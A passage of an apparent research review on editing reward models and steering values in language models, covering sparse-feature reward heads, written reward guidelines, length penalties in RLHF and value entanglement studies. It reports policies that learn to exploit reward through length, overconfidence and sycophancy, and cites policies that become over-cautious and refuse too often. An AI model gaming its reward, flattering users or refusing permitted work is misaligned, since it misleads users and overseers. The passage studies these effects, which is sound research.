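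The researchers tested the humour weights only on humour, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer can change one preference without changing others. Testing this would mean applying those weights to the questions on scientific rigour and comparing the accuracy with the original head's. The nearest evidence is the correlation between the weights fitted for different categories, which was about 0.87 between storytelling and humour and −0.35 between storytelling and scientific rigour. A developer who adjusted the model to prefer better storytelling would probably also make it prefer funnier answers, and might make it worse at judging scientific rigour.

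A single component can mix several preferences, even though the components are at right angles to each other. In Gemma, the same component was the best of the 100 at judging humour and tied for best on user-friendliness. In the earlier example, an activation has one entry for quality and one for agreement. If the response pairs vary equally in both, and the two are even slightly positively correlated, the principal components are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A head of (1, 0.5) gives them weights of 1.06 and 0.35. Setting the first weight to zero produces a head of (0.25, −0.25), which penalises agreement and has only a quarter of the original weight on quality. To get the desired head, (1, 0), the developer would have to set both weights to 0.71, and would need to know the original axes to work that out.

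Luo and colleagues didn't examine what each component stands for, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

### Heads that read sparse features

A sparse autoencoder offers many more controls, and most of them are inactive on any given response. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* presents a design called SARM, which takes the activation from the middle layer of a language model and discards the later layers. The autoencoder turns this activation into a long list of features, and the reward head adds them up:

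r = Σ zᵢ wᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight in the head. The version built on a three-billion-parameter model has about 49,000 features, of which at most 144 can be active at once. Changing a feature's weight does not change the reward for responses where that feature is inactive. Removing an ordinary direction can change the reward for almost any response, because nearly every activation has some component along it.

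To test this, the researchers picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses on RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. The scores of correct responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores, including those of incorrect responses to the same prompts, hardly changed. The edit therefore seems to have widened the gap between safe and unsafe responses, as intended.

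This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one feature and show the results only as score distributions. The second group combines thousands of responses on different subjects, so scores in a small category could change considerably without visibly altering the distribution. The researchers don't report accuracy after the edit. The largest SARM model was already right on 91.3% of safety questions, so strengthening its preference for safety couldn't have corrected many mistakes. Weakening a preference that causes errors would be a more useful test.

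The names of the features can also mislead. GPT-4o named each feature from texts that activated it. It named one feature "ethical considerations", but one of that feature's texts was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Increasing the feature's weight might therefore reward polite endings as well as ethical advice. Two other features, named "calculations and programming" and "general advice", shared an example sentence about reusable code. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* acknowledges that nothing guarantees that the features will match the concepts people care about.

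SARM makes it easy to strengthen a preference through one feature, but removing a preference could be as hard as it was in the GPT-J reward model, which still penalized web addresses after several features were removed.

The design itself doesn't seem to reduce general competence. Before any edit, the largest SARM model scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 and 66.5% for ArmoRM. Replacing the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4%. These results may depend on the fact that training changes the backbone layers below the autoencoder, although the autoencoder itself stays fixed. Changing those layers can make the features more useful for judging responses, but it can also change which inputs activate them.

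In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) freeze the whole language model and use publicly available autoencoders. For each preference task, they count how often each feature is active on preferred and rejected responses, and choose the 128 features that most favour each side. They then measure how far the activation lies along the direction of each of these 256 features, and train a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

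With the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, SparseRM had the highest accuracy on truthfulness of the reward models Liu and colleagues compared, and it beat most of them on two safety datasets. It had less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the others. The researchers present SparseRM as a way to build a reward model with few resources, and their main experiments don't include changing one preference in a finished model.

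SparseRM would also be harder to edit than SARM. Its measurements aren't sparse, because an activation can have a component along a feature's direction even when the autoencoder leaves that feature inactive. If two directions overlap, each measurement includes some of the other feature. The small network then combines all 256 measurements, so no single weight controls a feature's effect on the score.

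### Preferences written as text

A developer can also leave every weight unchanged and describe the preferences in words. *RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that judges edited images. A frozen vision-language model reads a set of guidelines and then compares the images. A second model, based on Claude, writes and revises the guidelines. They include Skills, which explain what to reward, and Tools, which give procedures for specific checks, such as reading the words in an image.

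The system starts with no guidelines and 100 examples that people have ranked. It uses about 70 to find mistakes and suggest changes, and keeps a change only if accuracy improves on the other 30 or so. It ended up with three Skills and four Tools. With these, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on separate image-editing tests rose from 30.3% to 45.7%. The same model fine-tuned on 200,000 comparisons reached 42.0%.

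Written guidelines can include conditions. Under one Skill, the model should penalise badly blended images but not an unrealistic scene that the user asked for. Conditions like this are hard to express with a linear head, as is a length preference that differs between summaries and tutorials.

But preferences written separately can still affect one another, because the model reads several guidelines together. Only 8.1% of proposed changes to Skills passed the accuracy check, compared with 41.4% for Tools. Zhang and colleagues say this is because Skills are hard to change without making other judgements worse. They may be right, but the check also rejects changes that make no difference, so we can't tell how many of the rejected changes were harmful. Accuracy on the held-out examples rose from 52.5% to 62.5% after the system cut the library from 13 guidelines to seven, which suggests that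 the guidelines had interfered with one another somewhat. The gain is probably exaggerated, because the system used the same few examples to choose the best of many versions.

Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to train an image generator. Its overall rating for editing rose from 3.32 to 3.52, but its rating for removing objects fell from 2.90 to 2.19. Training a generator on the fine-tuned reward model also lowered the rating for removing objects, to 2.58, so written preferences didn't prevent this side effect. These results are all for images, and the researchers didn't test how deliberately reversing one guideline affects other judgements.

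Other designs combine text with trainable weights. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a reward model that scores a robot on the attribute named in a text question. The same linear layer produces every score, and the question changes the layer's input activation. A developer can therefore choose which preference to apply, but changing what the model has learned about one attribute would still mean training weights that all the attributes share.

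*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that putting a user's preferences in the prompt isn't sufficient. Its method stores each user's preferences in a separate set of weights and updates them from that user's comparisons. This can keep one user's preferences from changing another's. But all of one user's preferences share the same weights, so updating one could still affect the rest.

With text, a developer can write a rule that rewards agreement only when the user is right, which a fixed bonus for agreement can't do. But the model still has to determine whether the user is right, and the rule doesn't provide the knowledge needed for that.

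## Training a policy on an edited reward

A policy trained on an edited reward can lose an ability even if the reward model has lost none. The main evidence comes from attempts to limit response length. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common way for policies to earn reward without improving is to exploit writing style, especially length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised length while training a policy, and the policy became worse at answering factual questions.

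### A charge for every token

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Lamparth and colleagues trained it with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The scores came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had edited. Here the researchers left the reward model alone and subtracted a charge for length from its score:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

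They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, so at the highest setting a response lost 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps, using different random seeds. They tested all twelve policies and the original model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the policy gave an answer and the probability that it was right. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

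| | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 (59–62) | 61 (59–63) | 62 (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 (53–58) | 52 (47–57) | 41 (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 (78–82) | 82 (80–83) | 84 (82–85) |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 (23–28) | 30 (26–34) | 41 (32–50) |
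| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers dropped after pushback (%) | 65 | 58 (52–64) | 65 (59–70) | 60 (54–66) |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy. The AUC here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

At λ = 8, responses were 17% shorter than without the penalty, but TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower. MMLU accuracy held steady, so the policy hadn't become worse at everything. Training without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so the damage came from the penalty and not from RLHF itself.

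The policy became worse at answering questions, but the reward model lost no competence. Its weights never changed, so a benchmark run on Skywork-Llama-8B would give the same result before and after the experiment. For two responses of the same length, the gap in penalised reward equals the gap in the original reward.

When an edit stops a policy from earning reward through one feature, training pushes it towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, as the edits to hedging showed, and hedging also makes answers longer. A length penalty therefore gives the policy a second incentive to sound certain.

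That may be part of the explanation, but the numbers don't show that it is the main part. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't measure whether the reward depended more on confidence in the trained policy's responses, or whether the policy refused more questions. They also measured confidence as a stated probability, which differs from hedging in ordinary conversation.

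The four policies at λ = 8 must also have differed widely in accuracy. The interval for their average runs from 29% to 52%, which is too wide to come from sampling error on 1,000 questions, about 3 points in each direction for a single policy. One or two badly damaged policies could account for much of the average drop in accuracy.

The size of the penalty matters too. Lamparth and colleagues capped responses at 256 tokens during training, and without a penalty the average length grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, so there was little extra length to remove. At λ = 4 the average fell to 188 tokens, close to the original, and most of the changes in accuracy and confidence were within the margin of error. They attribute this to having only four seeds, but the harm is clear only at the setting that made responses 11% shorter than the original model's.

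### What subtracting a feature leaves unchanged

To describe such edits in general, Lamparth and colleagues start by naming some features of a response, such as length, confidence and agreement, and measuring each as a number φ. They then fit the reward as a weighted sum of the features on a fixed set of test responses:

r = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + remainder

The weights g are the ones that make the average squared remainder as small as possible. With the features collected in a vector Φ, and E standing for an average over the test responses, they are

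g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ r]

This list of weights is the reward's linear reliance on the features. Each weight gᵢ is how many points the fitted reward gains when feature i rises by one unit and the other named features stay the same.

The simplest edit subtracts one term, giving r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ, and leaves the other terms and the remainder unchanged. In a least-squares fit, the remainder's average product with every feature is zero, and the subtraction doesn't change this. The best fit for r′ therefore has a weight of zero on feature i and the old weights on all the others.

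On the test responses, the edit is contained, as a developer would want. It also avoids the problem described in the theory section, where the estimated direction for agreement included part of quality, as long as quality is one of the named features.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the responses of a trained policy, because the best-fitting weights can depend on the responses used to fit them. Suppose a reward model gives 4L − L² points to a response of L hundred tokens, so that each extra token helps less than the one before. If the test responses are spread evenly around 100 tokens, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2, and subtracting 2L removes the preference for length there. But if the policy writes responses of around 200 tokens, where the original reward was already flat, the edited reward, 2L − L², falls by about 2 points per extra hundred tokens.

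Something similar happens in DPO, where the reward is implicit in the policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park and colleagues, 2024), which found that the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on responses like the training data, but substantially on the policy's own responses. Adding a length penalty made the outputs shorter, but length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 penalised settings.

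The policy can also shift when the reward is a weighted sum with the same weights everywhere. Training makes whole responses more likely, with all the features they contain. If the starting model's longer responses are also more hesitant, rewarding length makes the policy more hesitant. Removing that reward makes the policy more confident, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

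Lamparth and colleagues classify edits by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the edited reward. They check whether the true quality of the responses rose or fell and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed.

A toy model can produce every outcome. Let the reward be length + confidence + accuracy, where only accuracy matters to users, and let the edit remove length. Suppose that under the starting policy each feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, and that the constant β in the RLHF formula is 1. Removing length from the reward then shifts the average of each other feature by the negative of its correlation with length.

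| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the starting policy's long answers are mostly padded and wrong, removing the reward for length works as intended, raising accuracy and changing nothing else. If those answers are also hesitant, accuracy still improves, but the policy becomes more confident too. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this unintended change.

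In the table, substitution occurs when long answers are hesitant but more often right, so the edit makes the policy more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues put their λ = 8 policies in this category. They also include cases where confidence changes but accuracy doesn't, as a neutral kind of substitution. In overcorrection, long answers are more accurate because they contain more careful work, and the edit discourages that work without affecting confidence. If length is unrelated to both confidence and accuracy, the edit doesn't change the average of either.

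The outcome can also depend on the test responses used to estimate g. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward with an added squared term for length. Lowering the average length of the test responses by 1.5 standard deviations changed the estimated weight on length from 1.0 to −1.4. Subtracting the weight of 1.0 led to harmful substitution, while subtracting the weight of −1.4 led to contaminated success. They also tested the theory on reward models fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons. The outcome matched the prediction in all 50 repeats of each of the eight settings.

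### Why test scores can't settle the outcome

The same small model shows that a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart. Suppose a developer tests the reward before and after the edit on responses in which length, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. The reward, the edit and the test responses are the same in every row of the table, so the test results are too. The rows differ only in how these features are correlated in the starting policy's responses.

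Any score computed from the test set must therefore be the same in all five cases. This includes ranking accuracy, accuracy with style held constant, the correlation between reward and length, and even a score that used the true quality of every test response. But the five trained policies all differ, so such scores can't be used to predict which outcome the developer will get. Adding more test questions or measuring more features on the same responses wouldn't help.

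The proof makes sense because a test set can't contain information about a policy whose outputs were not sampled to build it. Benchmarks are still useful, since a better test score makes a better policy more likely, though it doesn't guarantee one. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) with ten reward models, in which another reward model stood in for true quality. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with performance after PPO.

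When the test responses come from the starting policy, a developer can estimate the outcome of training in advance. The RLHF formula gives how much more likely training should make each response, and the developer weights the responses by those amounts. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the starting policy almost never writes.

Otherwise the developer has to look at what the policies do. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring true quality and the average of every unwanted feature in both policies' responses is enough. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. True quality is hard to measure in practice, so they recommend a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two or more starting policies from different model families. Best-of-N selection or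 a short training run can substitute for full training.

If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with weaker edits. If one of them beats the unedited reward, the full edit was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and adjusting the strength won't recover it.

### Two length corrections compared

Lamparth and colleagues checked the two length corrections described earlier, direction removal and the regression on length, for the same gap between testing and use, again with best-of-64 selection. The regression was designed to reduce the correlation between reward and length, and in AlpacaEval responses pooled across prompts, it reduced the average strength of that correlation from 0.316 to 0.037.

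Among responses to the same prompt, however, the regression often replaced a mild preference for long answers with a preference for short ones:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation with length, before | After regression | Length-adjusted win rate against the unedited model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1 |
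| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2 |

On GSM8K the error went the other way, and all five models ended up preferring longer answers to the same problem.

These results show clearly that a correction can pass its own test and still leave a bias when the reward model is used. They provide much weaker evidence about the damage that follows, because all five win rates are within two percentage points of 50%, and the model with the strongest new preference for short answers had the highest one. The researchers also didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so they can't tell whether the two losses were substitution or overcorrection.

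Direction removal did better than the regression in the earlier results, but the comparison somewhat favours it. The researchers used the regression's default settings, and three of them had helped develop direction removal.

### Shorter answers that side with the user

Substitution requires unwanted features that tend to occur together. To see whether length and sycophancy do, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model then labelled each response by whether it endorsed what the poster had done.

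Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others, after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This could be because it takes more words to tell someone tactfully that they were wrong. Whatever the reason, a length penalty would penalize endorsing responses less on average.

The link between response length and sycophancy depends on how sycophancy is measured. In a separate query, the eight models also gave a one-word verdict on each post. Those verdicts were not reliably related to the length of the full response, and they agreed with the endorsement labels only 72% of the time.

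Other evidence suggests the opposite. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi and colleagues, 2026), which reports that policies trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also came to exploit the other more. If that is typical, discouraging verbosity might also reduce sycophancy.

In the length-penalty experiment, sycophancy didn't clearly change. But that test measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, which is different from approving of someone's conduct. The original model already abandoned correct answers 65% of the time, so the rate also had limited room to rise.

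### The evidence in 30 published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in RLHF and DPO. None had enough evidence to establish a clean success. For five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence was their own best-of-N comparison. Twelve others improved the quality of a policy's responses, but the evidence didn't cover a stated list of other unwanted features. Nobody had measured how the remaining thirteen affected the quality of a policy's responses.

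The review found that important measurements are missing. None of the studies measured confidence in the policy's responses, the feature that a length penalty seems most likely to disturb. This doesn't show that the methods fail, and any of the twelve might have worked without side effects.

Benchmarks can also miss improvements. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues describe, Shen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a reward model to be more consistent, and its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point. But people rated the PPO policy trained on it useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the policy trained on the original. The experiment used a single training run and didn't test for other changes in the policy.

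### How far the result extends

The length-penalty experiment used one three-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The closest related result is in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao and colleagues, 2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite. It applied the same kind of penalty with PPO to three policies of seven or eight billion parameters. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the policies became over-cautious, refusing too often. This supports the idea that a length penalty leaves other ways to exploit the reward. However, the paper only gives examples of the refusals and doesn't measure whether policies trained without the penalty refused less, so it can't show that the penalty caused them.

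A length penalty on the score may also behave differently from an edit inside the reward model. The theory covers both because training depends only on the final score. But an internal edit changes how the model scores whatever its length direction represents, whereas the penalty lowers the score by the same amount for a useful explanation as for padding of the same length.

The penalty may not have reduced the reward's dependence on length. Lamparth and colleagues define a mitigation as an edit that brings the weight on its target closer to zero, but they used fixed penalties instead of estimating that weight. Skywork-Llama-8B had only a weak preference for longer answers to the same prompt, so a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens could have replaced it with a stronger preference for shorter ones. Training the same policy on a reward model with its length direction removed would be a fairer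 test of internal editing.

Another objection is that the classification depends on which features someone names and which of them count as unwanted. If users wanted a confident tone, the λ = 8 policies would count as overcorrection. If MMLU accuracy were the measure of true quality instead of TriviaQA accuracy, the same policies would show no loss. Factual accuracy fell under either label, but whether the policy swapped one bias for another depends on what counts as a bias.

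Naming more features helps, but even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, tested 17 attributes on the same Skywork model and found 10 that the reward model favoured and a language-model judge disliked. They included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials. A developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy would miss a policy that learned to exploit either of these.

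Some policies trained on corrected rewards show large gains without obvious harm. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a method that rescales rewards during GRPO to discourage unnecessary length. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-8B's average response length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the rescaled reward it was 1,178, and the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. During training, responses became longer, then shorter again as the gains levelled off.

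This policy probably did better partly because it had a real problem to correct. Its responses doubled in length without the correction, which brought them back to their original length. The strongest penalty on the small Llama model, by contrast, pushed responses well below their original length. A higher chat score still doesn't show that the correction had no side effects, because a policy can improve on it while also becoming more confident than its accuracy justifies. The DPO policies that Shinoda and colleagues trained on labels from edited reward models were almost unchanged in truthfulness, but those edits had barely altered the labels.

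## Changing values in language models that are not reward models

Developers build reward models from ordinary language models. If two values share directions in a language model's activations, they probably still share them when preference training begins. Reward models also inherit values from the language models they are built from, which suggests that this training doesn't undo everything. Language models allow broader tests too, because they can rate grammar, estimate prices and solve problems, whereas a reward model only returns a score.

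The results from reward models may not fully apply to other language models. Most edits to language models change the middle layers, where side effects are harder to predict than at a reward model's last layer. A language model also has separate output weights for every word, so it can use many directions that a single reward head ignores. Preference training also changes the backbone, which could make the representations of two values more distinct or more alike.

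### Good deeds, good grammar and high prices

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People judged the two qualities separately, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their moral and grammatical ratings of the 68 sentences. To vary economic value, the researchers added an irrelevant object of known price to each sentence, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

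Language models then rated the sentences for each kind of value on a scale from −10 to 10. The table compares some models' ratings with the human moral and grammatical ratings and with the objects' retail prices:

| Correlation of | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with grammaticality | Economic ratings with morality | Economic ratings with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
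| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77, and the grammar of one about paying for clean water projects 9.29. The model confused morality with grammar only when rating grammar. Its moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's moral ratings and almost none with grammaticality.

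Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 Nano barely mixed morality into grammar, and the large closed models didn't show the effect. Across all the models tested, though, the number of parameters didn't predict how strong the effect was. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence against superposition as the cause, but it isn't decisive because larger models may also store more features.

The economic results are harder to interpret. The models rated the economic value of whole sentences, and donating a kidney may well be worth more than selling counterfeit medicine, whatever object is nearby. The researchers compared these ratings with retail prices and didn't collect human ratings, so we don't know whether people would have rated the sentences differently.

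Text probability explains little of the grammar result. Immoral and ungrammatical sentences could both get lower ratings simply because they are unusual, so the researchers measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, perplexity had a correlation of −0.59 with the grammar ratings but only −0.15 with the moral ratings. When the researchers chose sentences so that the ungrammatical ones had no higher perplexity than the grammatical ones, the moral and grammar ratings still had a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.46 originally.

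The activations show a similar overlap. Cho and colleagues computed a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions, and a grammatical direction from sentences like "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". The correlation between test sentences' positions along the two directions was strongest at layer 21 of Qwen 2.5 7B, where it reached 0.75. In the theory section's worked example, the direction for agreement was slanted because its examples also differed in quality. A similar slant is unlikely here, because sentences about going to the store have no moral content.

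Moral and economic value were positively correlated in an early layer of the same model (0.37) but strongly negatively correlated in layer 17 (−0.80), so the same edit could have opposite side effects in different layers. The base models showed the overlaps too, so RLHF isn't needed to produce them. The researchers suspect the overlaps come from the many meanings of words like "good".

### What happened when researchers reversed the moral direction

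To find out whether the overlap affects behaviour, Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction p. Ordinary direction removal didn't affect the models' moral ratings reliably, so they subtracted twice the component:

h′ = h − 2(p · h)p

This reverses the moral component instead of deleting it. In the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Two other models gave similar results, and ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, showed no consistent change.

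It is a little odd that reversing the moral component makes the grammar ratings more accurate. Suppose a grammar rating equals g + (a + b)m, where g is the sentence's grammaticality, m is its moral value, a is the moral influence that passes through the reversed direction, and b is the moral influence that reaches the rating by another route, such as the later layers. After the reversal, the rating is g + (b − a)m. If b is zero, the moral influence changes sign but not size, so the ratings should be no more accurate. They improve only if some of the influence takes another route, and the two parts cancel completely when a equals b. The moral ratings also suggest that there is another route, since a complete reversal would have made their correlation with people's ratings negative.

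At the last layer of a single-score reward model, there is no other route to the score, so the same reversal would turn a preference into its opposite, as a removal strength of α = 2 would in the edits by Fein and colleagues. The more general finding that entanglement doesn't always make an edit harmful may carry over. If a moral preference interferes with a judgement about grammar or price, weakening the preference can improve that judgement.

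### A direction for being on the right track

Rating grammar is a modest skill. It would be more worrying if a model used one signal both to represent its preferences and to track whether its work is going well. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looks for such a signal in Qwen3-8B. It uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of the reward a system can expect from its current position.

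The researchers generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion from a list of 50, such as containing a dash, and the user replies only "+1" or "−1". At some point the assistant works out the criterion and from then on satisfies it at the first attempt. The researchers took the first paragraph after this discovery and split it at the word or symbol that satisfied the criterion, because the assistant hasn't yet earned its reward before the split and is assured of it afterward. The value axis is the average activation after the split minus the average before it, averaged over all the conversations.

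On 25 new criteria, the axis distinguished words after the split from words before it with an AUC above 0.95. However, the words after the split always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that only tracked position would pass the same test.

The tests on other tasks avoid this problem. Qwen attempted 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then had to say whether its answer was correct. Activations along the axis just before it replied separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUC above 0.75. They were higher for "yes" than for "no", but this reversed when Qwen was asked whether its answer was *incorrect*, so the axis isn't just a direction for saying yes.

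Jiang and colleagues also had the model read correct and damaged solutions to 225 programming problems, which is close to what a reward model does. The correct versions generally lay higher on the axis. The difference was largest for shuffled lines (1.05 standard deviations) and variable names shortened to single letters (0.69), and smaller for bugs and syntax errors. Renaming a variable doesn't make a program wrong, so the axis seems to respond to how orderly code looks as well as to whether it works.

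To see what the axis does, the researchers added it to the activations at layer 21 while the model was working:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the push. With a positive α, the model more often predicted that its partial solutions would turn out correct, and it was less likely to signal a change of course with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". Its programs had fewer lines, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects). With a negative α, the model expressed more doubt about its work, backtracked more and wrote long, rambling comments.

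These tests measure confidence and style of work, not accuracy. A model that stops rechecking its mathematics will presumably make more mistakes, unless the rechecking wasn't catching any. The paper prints three versions of one program, produced with a negative push, no push and a positive push along the axis. The program should decide whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. All three versions wrongly reject turning "21" into "12", which takes a single sort. In this example, the program was already wrong without a push, and the positive push only removed its type hints.

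### A taste for a word, and its effect on code

The experiment closest to a preference edit used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", from a short list. After training, the copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The training did not refer to the value axis, but the preferred word scored highest on it among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. Scores on the axis also rose when the word appeared in ordinary sentences, about 25 times as much as for words that other copies had learned to prefer.

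Jiang and colleagues then asked 20 of these copies to solve the programming problems and use their preferred word in function and variable names. The programs became shorter, with fewer comments and type hints, as they had when the researchers pushed the axis up. Using other words made little difference. For copies trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect.

Training the model to have a meaningless preference for a word therefore changed how it approached an unrelated task. This off-target effect appeared only when the preferred word was present, and the researchers measured how much the model explained its code, not whether the code ran correctly. If a reward model relied on a similar axis to judge solutions, training it to like a word might make it overrate the correctness of programs that contain the word. Unlike a fixed bonus for the word, this could also make the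 model less sensitive to errors elsewhere in the program. This is a guess, because the experiment covers only one ordinary language model.

The same paper gives some evidence that liking and confidence are separable. The researchers built another direction by comparing whole paragraphs from before and after the assistant's first positive feedback. When they pushed the words for one option in the user's prompt along this direction, the model picked that option 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Pushing the same words along the value axis didn't make the model pick the option more often. The new direction seems to represent how good a thing is, while the value axis seems to represent how well the assistant is doing. To change a reward model's taste without changing its confidence, a developer would need the two to be separable in reward models too.

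### Steering one cultural value moves another

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) measured how much of the resulting change falls outside the intended target. They used the two axes on which the World Values Survey places countries, which run from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. For each axis, they wrote two-choice dilemmas about family, work and law, and recorded the probability that a model gave to each choice. They used half of the 600 dilemmas to find the steering directions and the other half to test them.

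They define the entanglement ratio as

E = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means a perfectly contained change, and a ratio of 1 means that the side effect is as large as the intended effect. Three models with three to four billion parameters had these ratios:

| | Steering alone | Steering with a prompt describing the country |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
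| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Adding a prompt reduced the spillover considerably in Llama and only slightly in the other two models. The ratio also depended on the subject. With the prompt, Llama's ratio was 0.36 on legal dilemmas and 0.83 on dilemmas about work.

High ratios may partly reflect real cultural patterns rather than errors in the models. The two axes are also correlated across countries (0.474), and a model that had learned real cultural patterns should reproduce this. If the axes have similar spreads, that correlation would predict a ratio of about 0.47, so most of the models seem to link the values more tightly than countries do. Part of the overlap may also come from the survey, which counts attitudes to abortion towards one axis and attitudes to homosexuality towards the other. A general shift towards tolerance would move both.

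As with agreement and correctness in reward models, the developer has to decide whether changing both attributes is a side effect or the appropriate result.

Steering moderately lowered the models' accuracy on general knowledge questions. On 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Llama, 2.7 for Qwen and 4.4 for Gemma. Drops of this kind aren't unique to steering, since giving Gemma the detailed country prompt without steering lowered its accuracy by 4.6 points.

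### One axis for many conflicts

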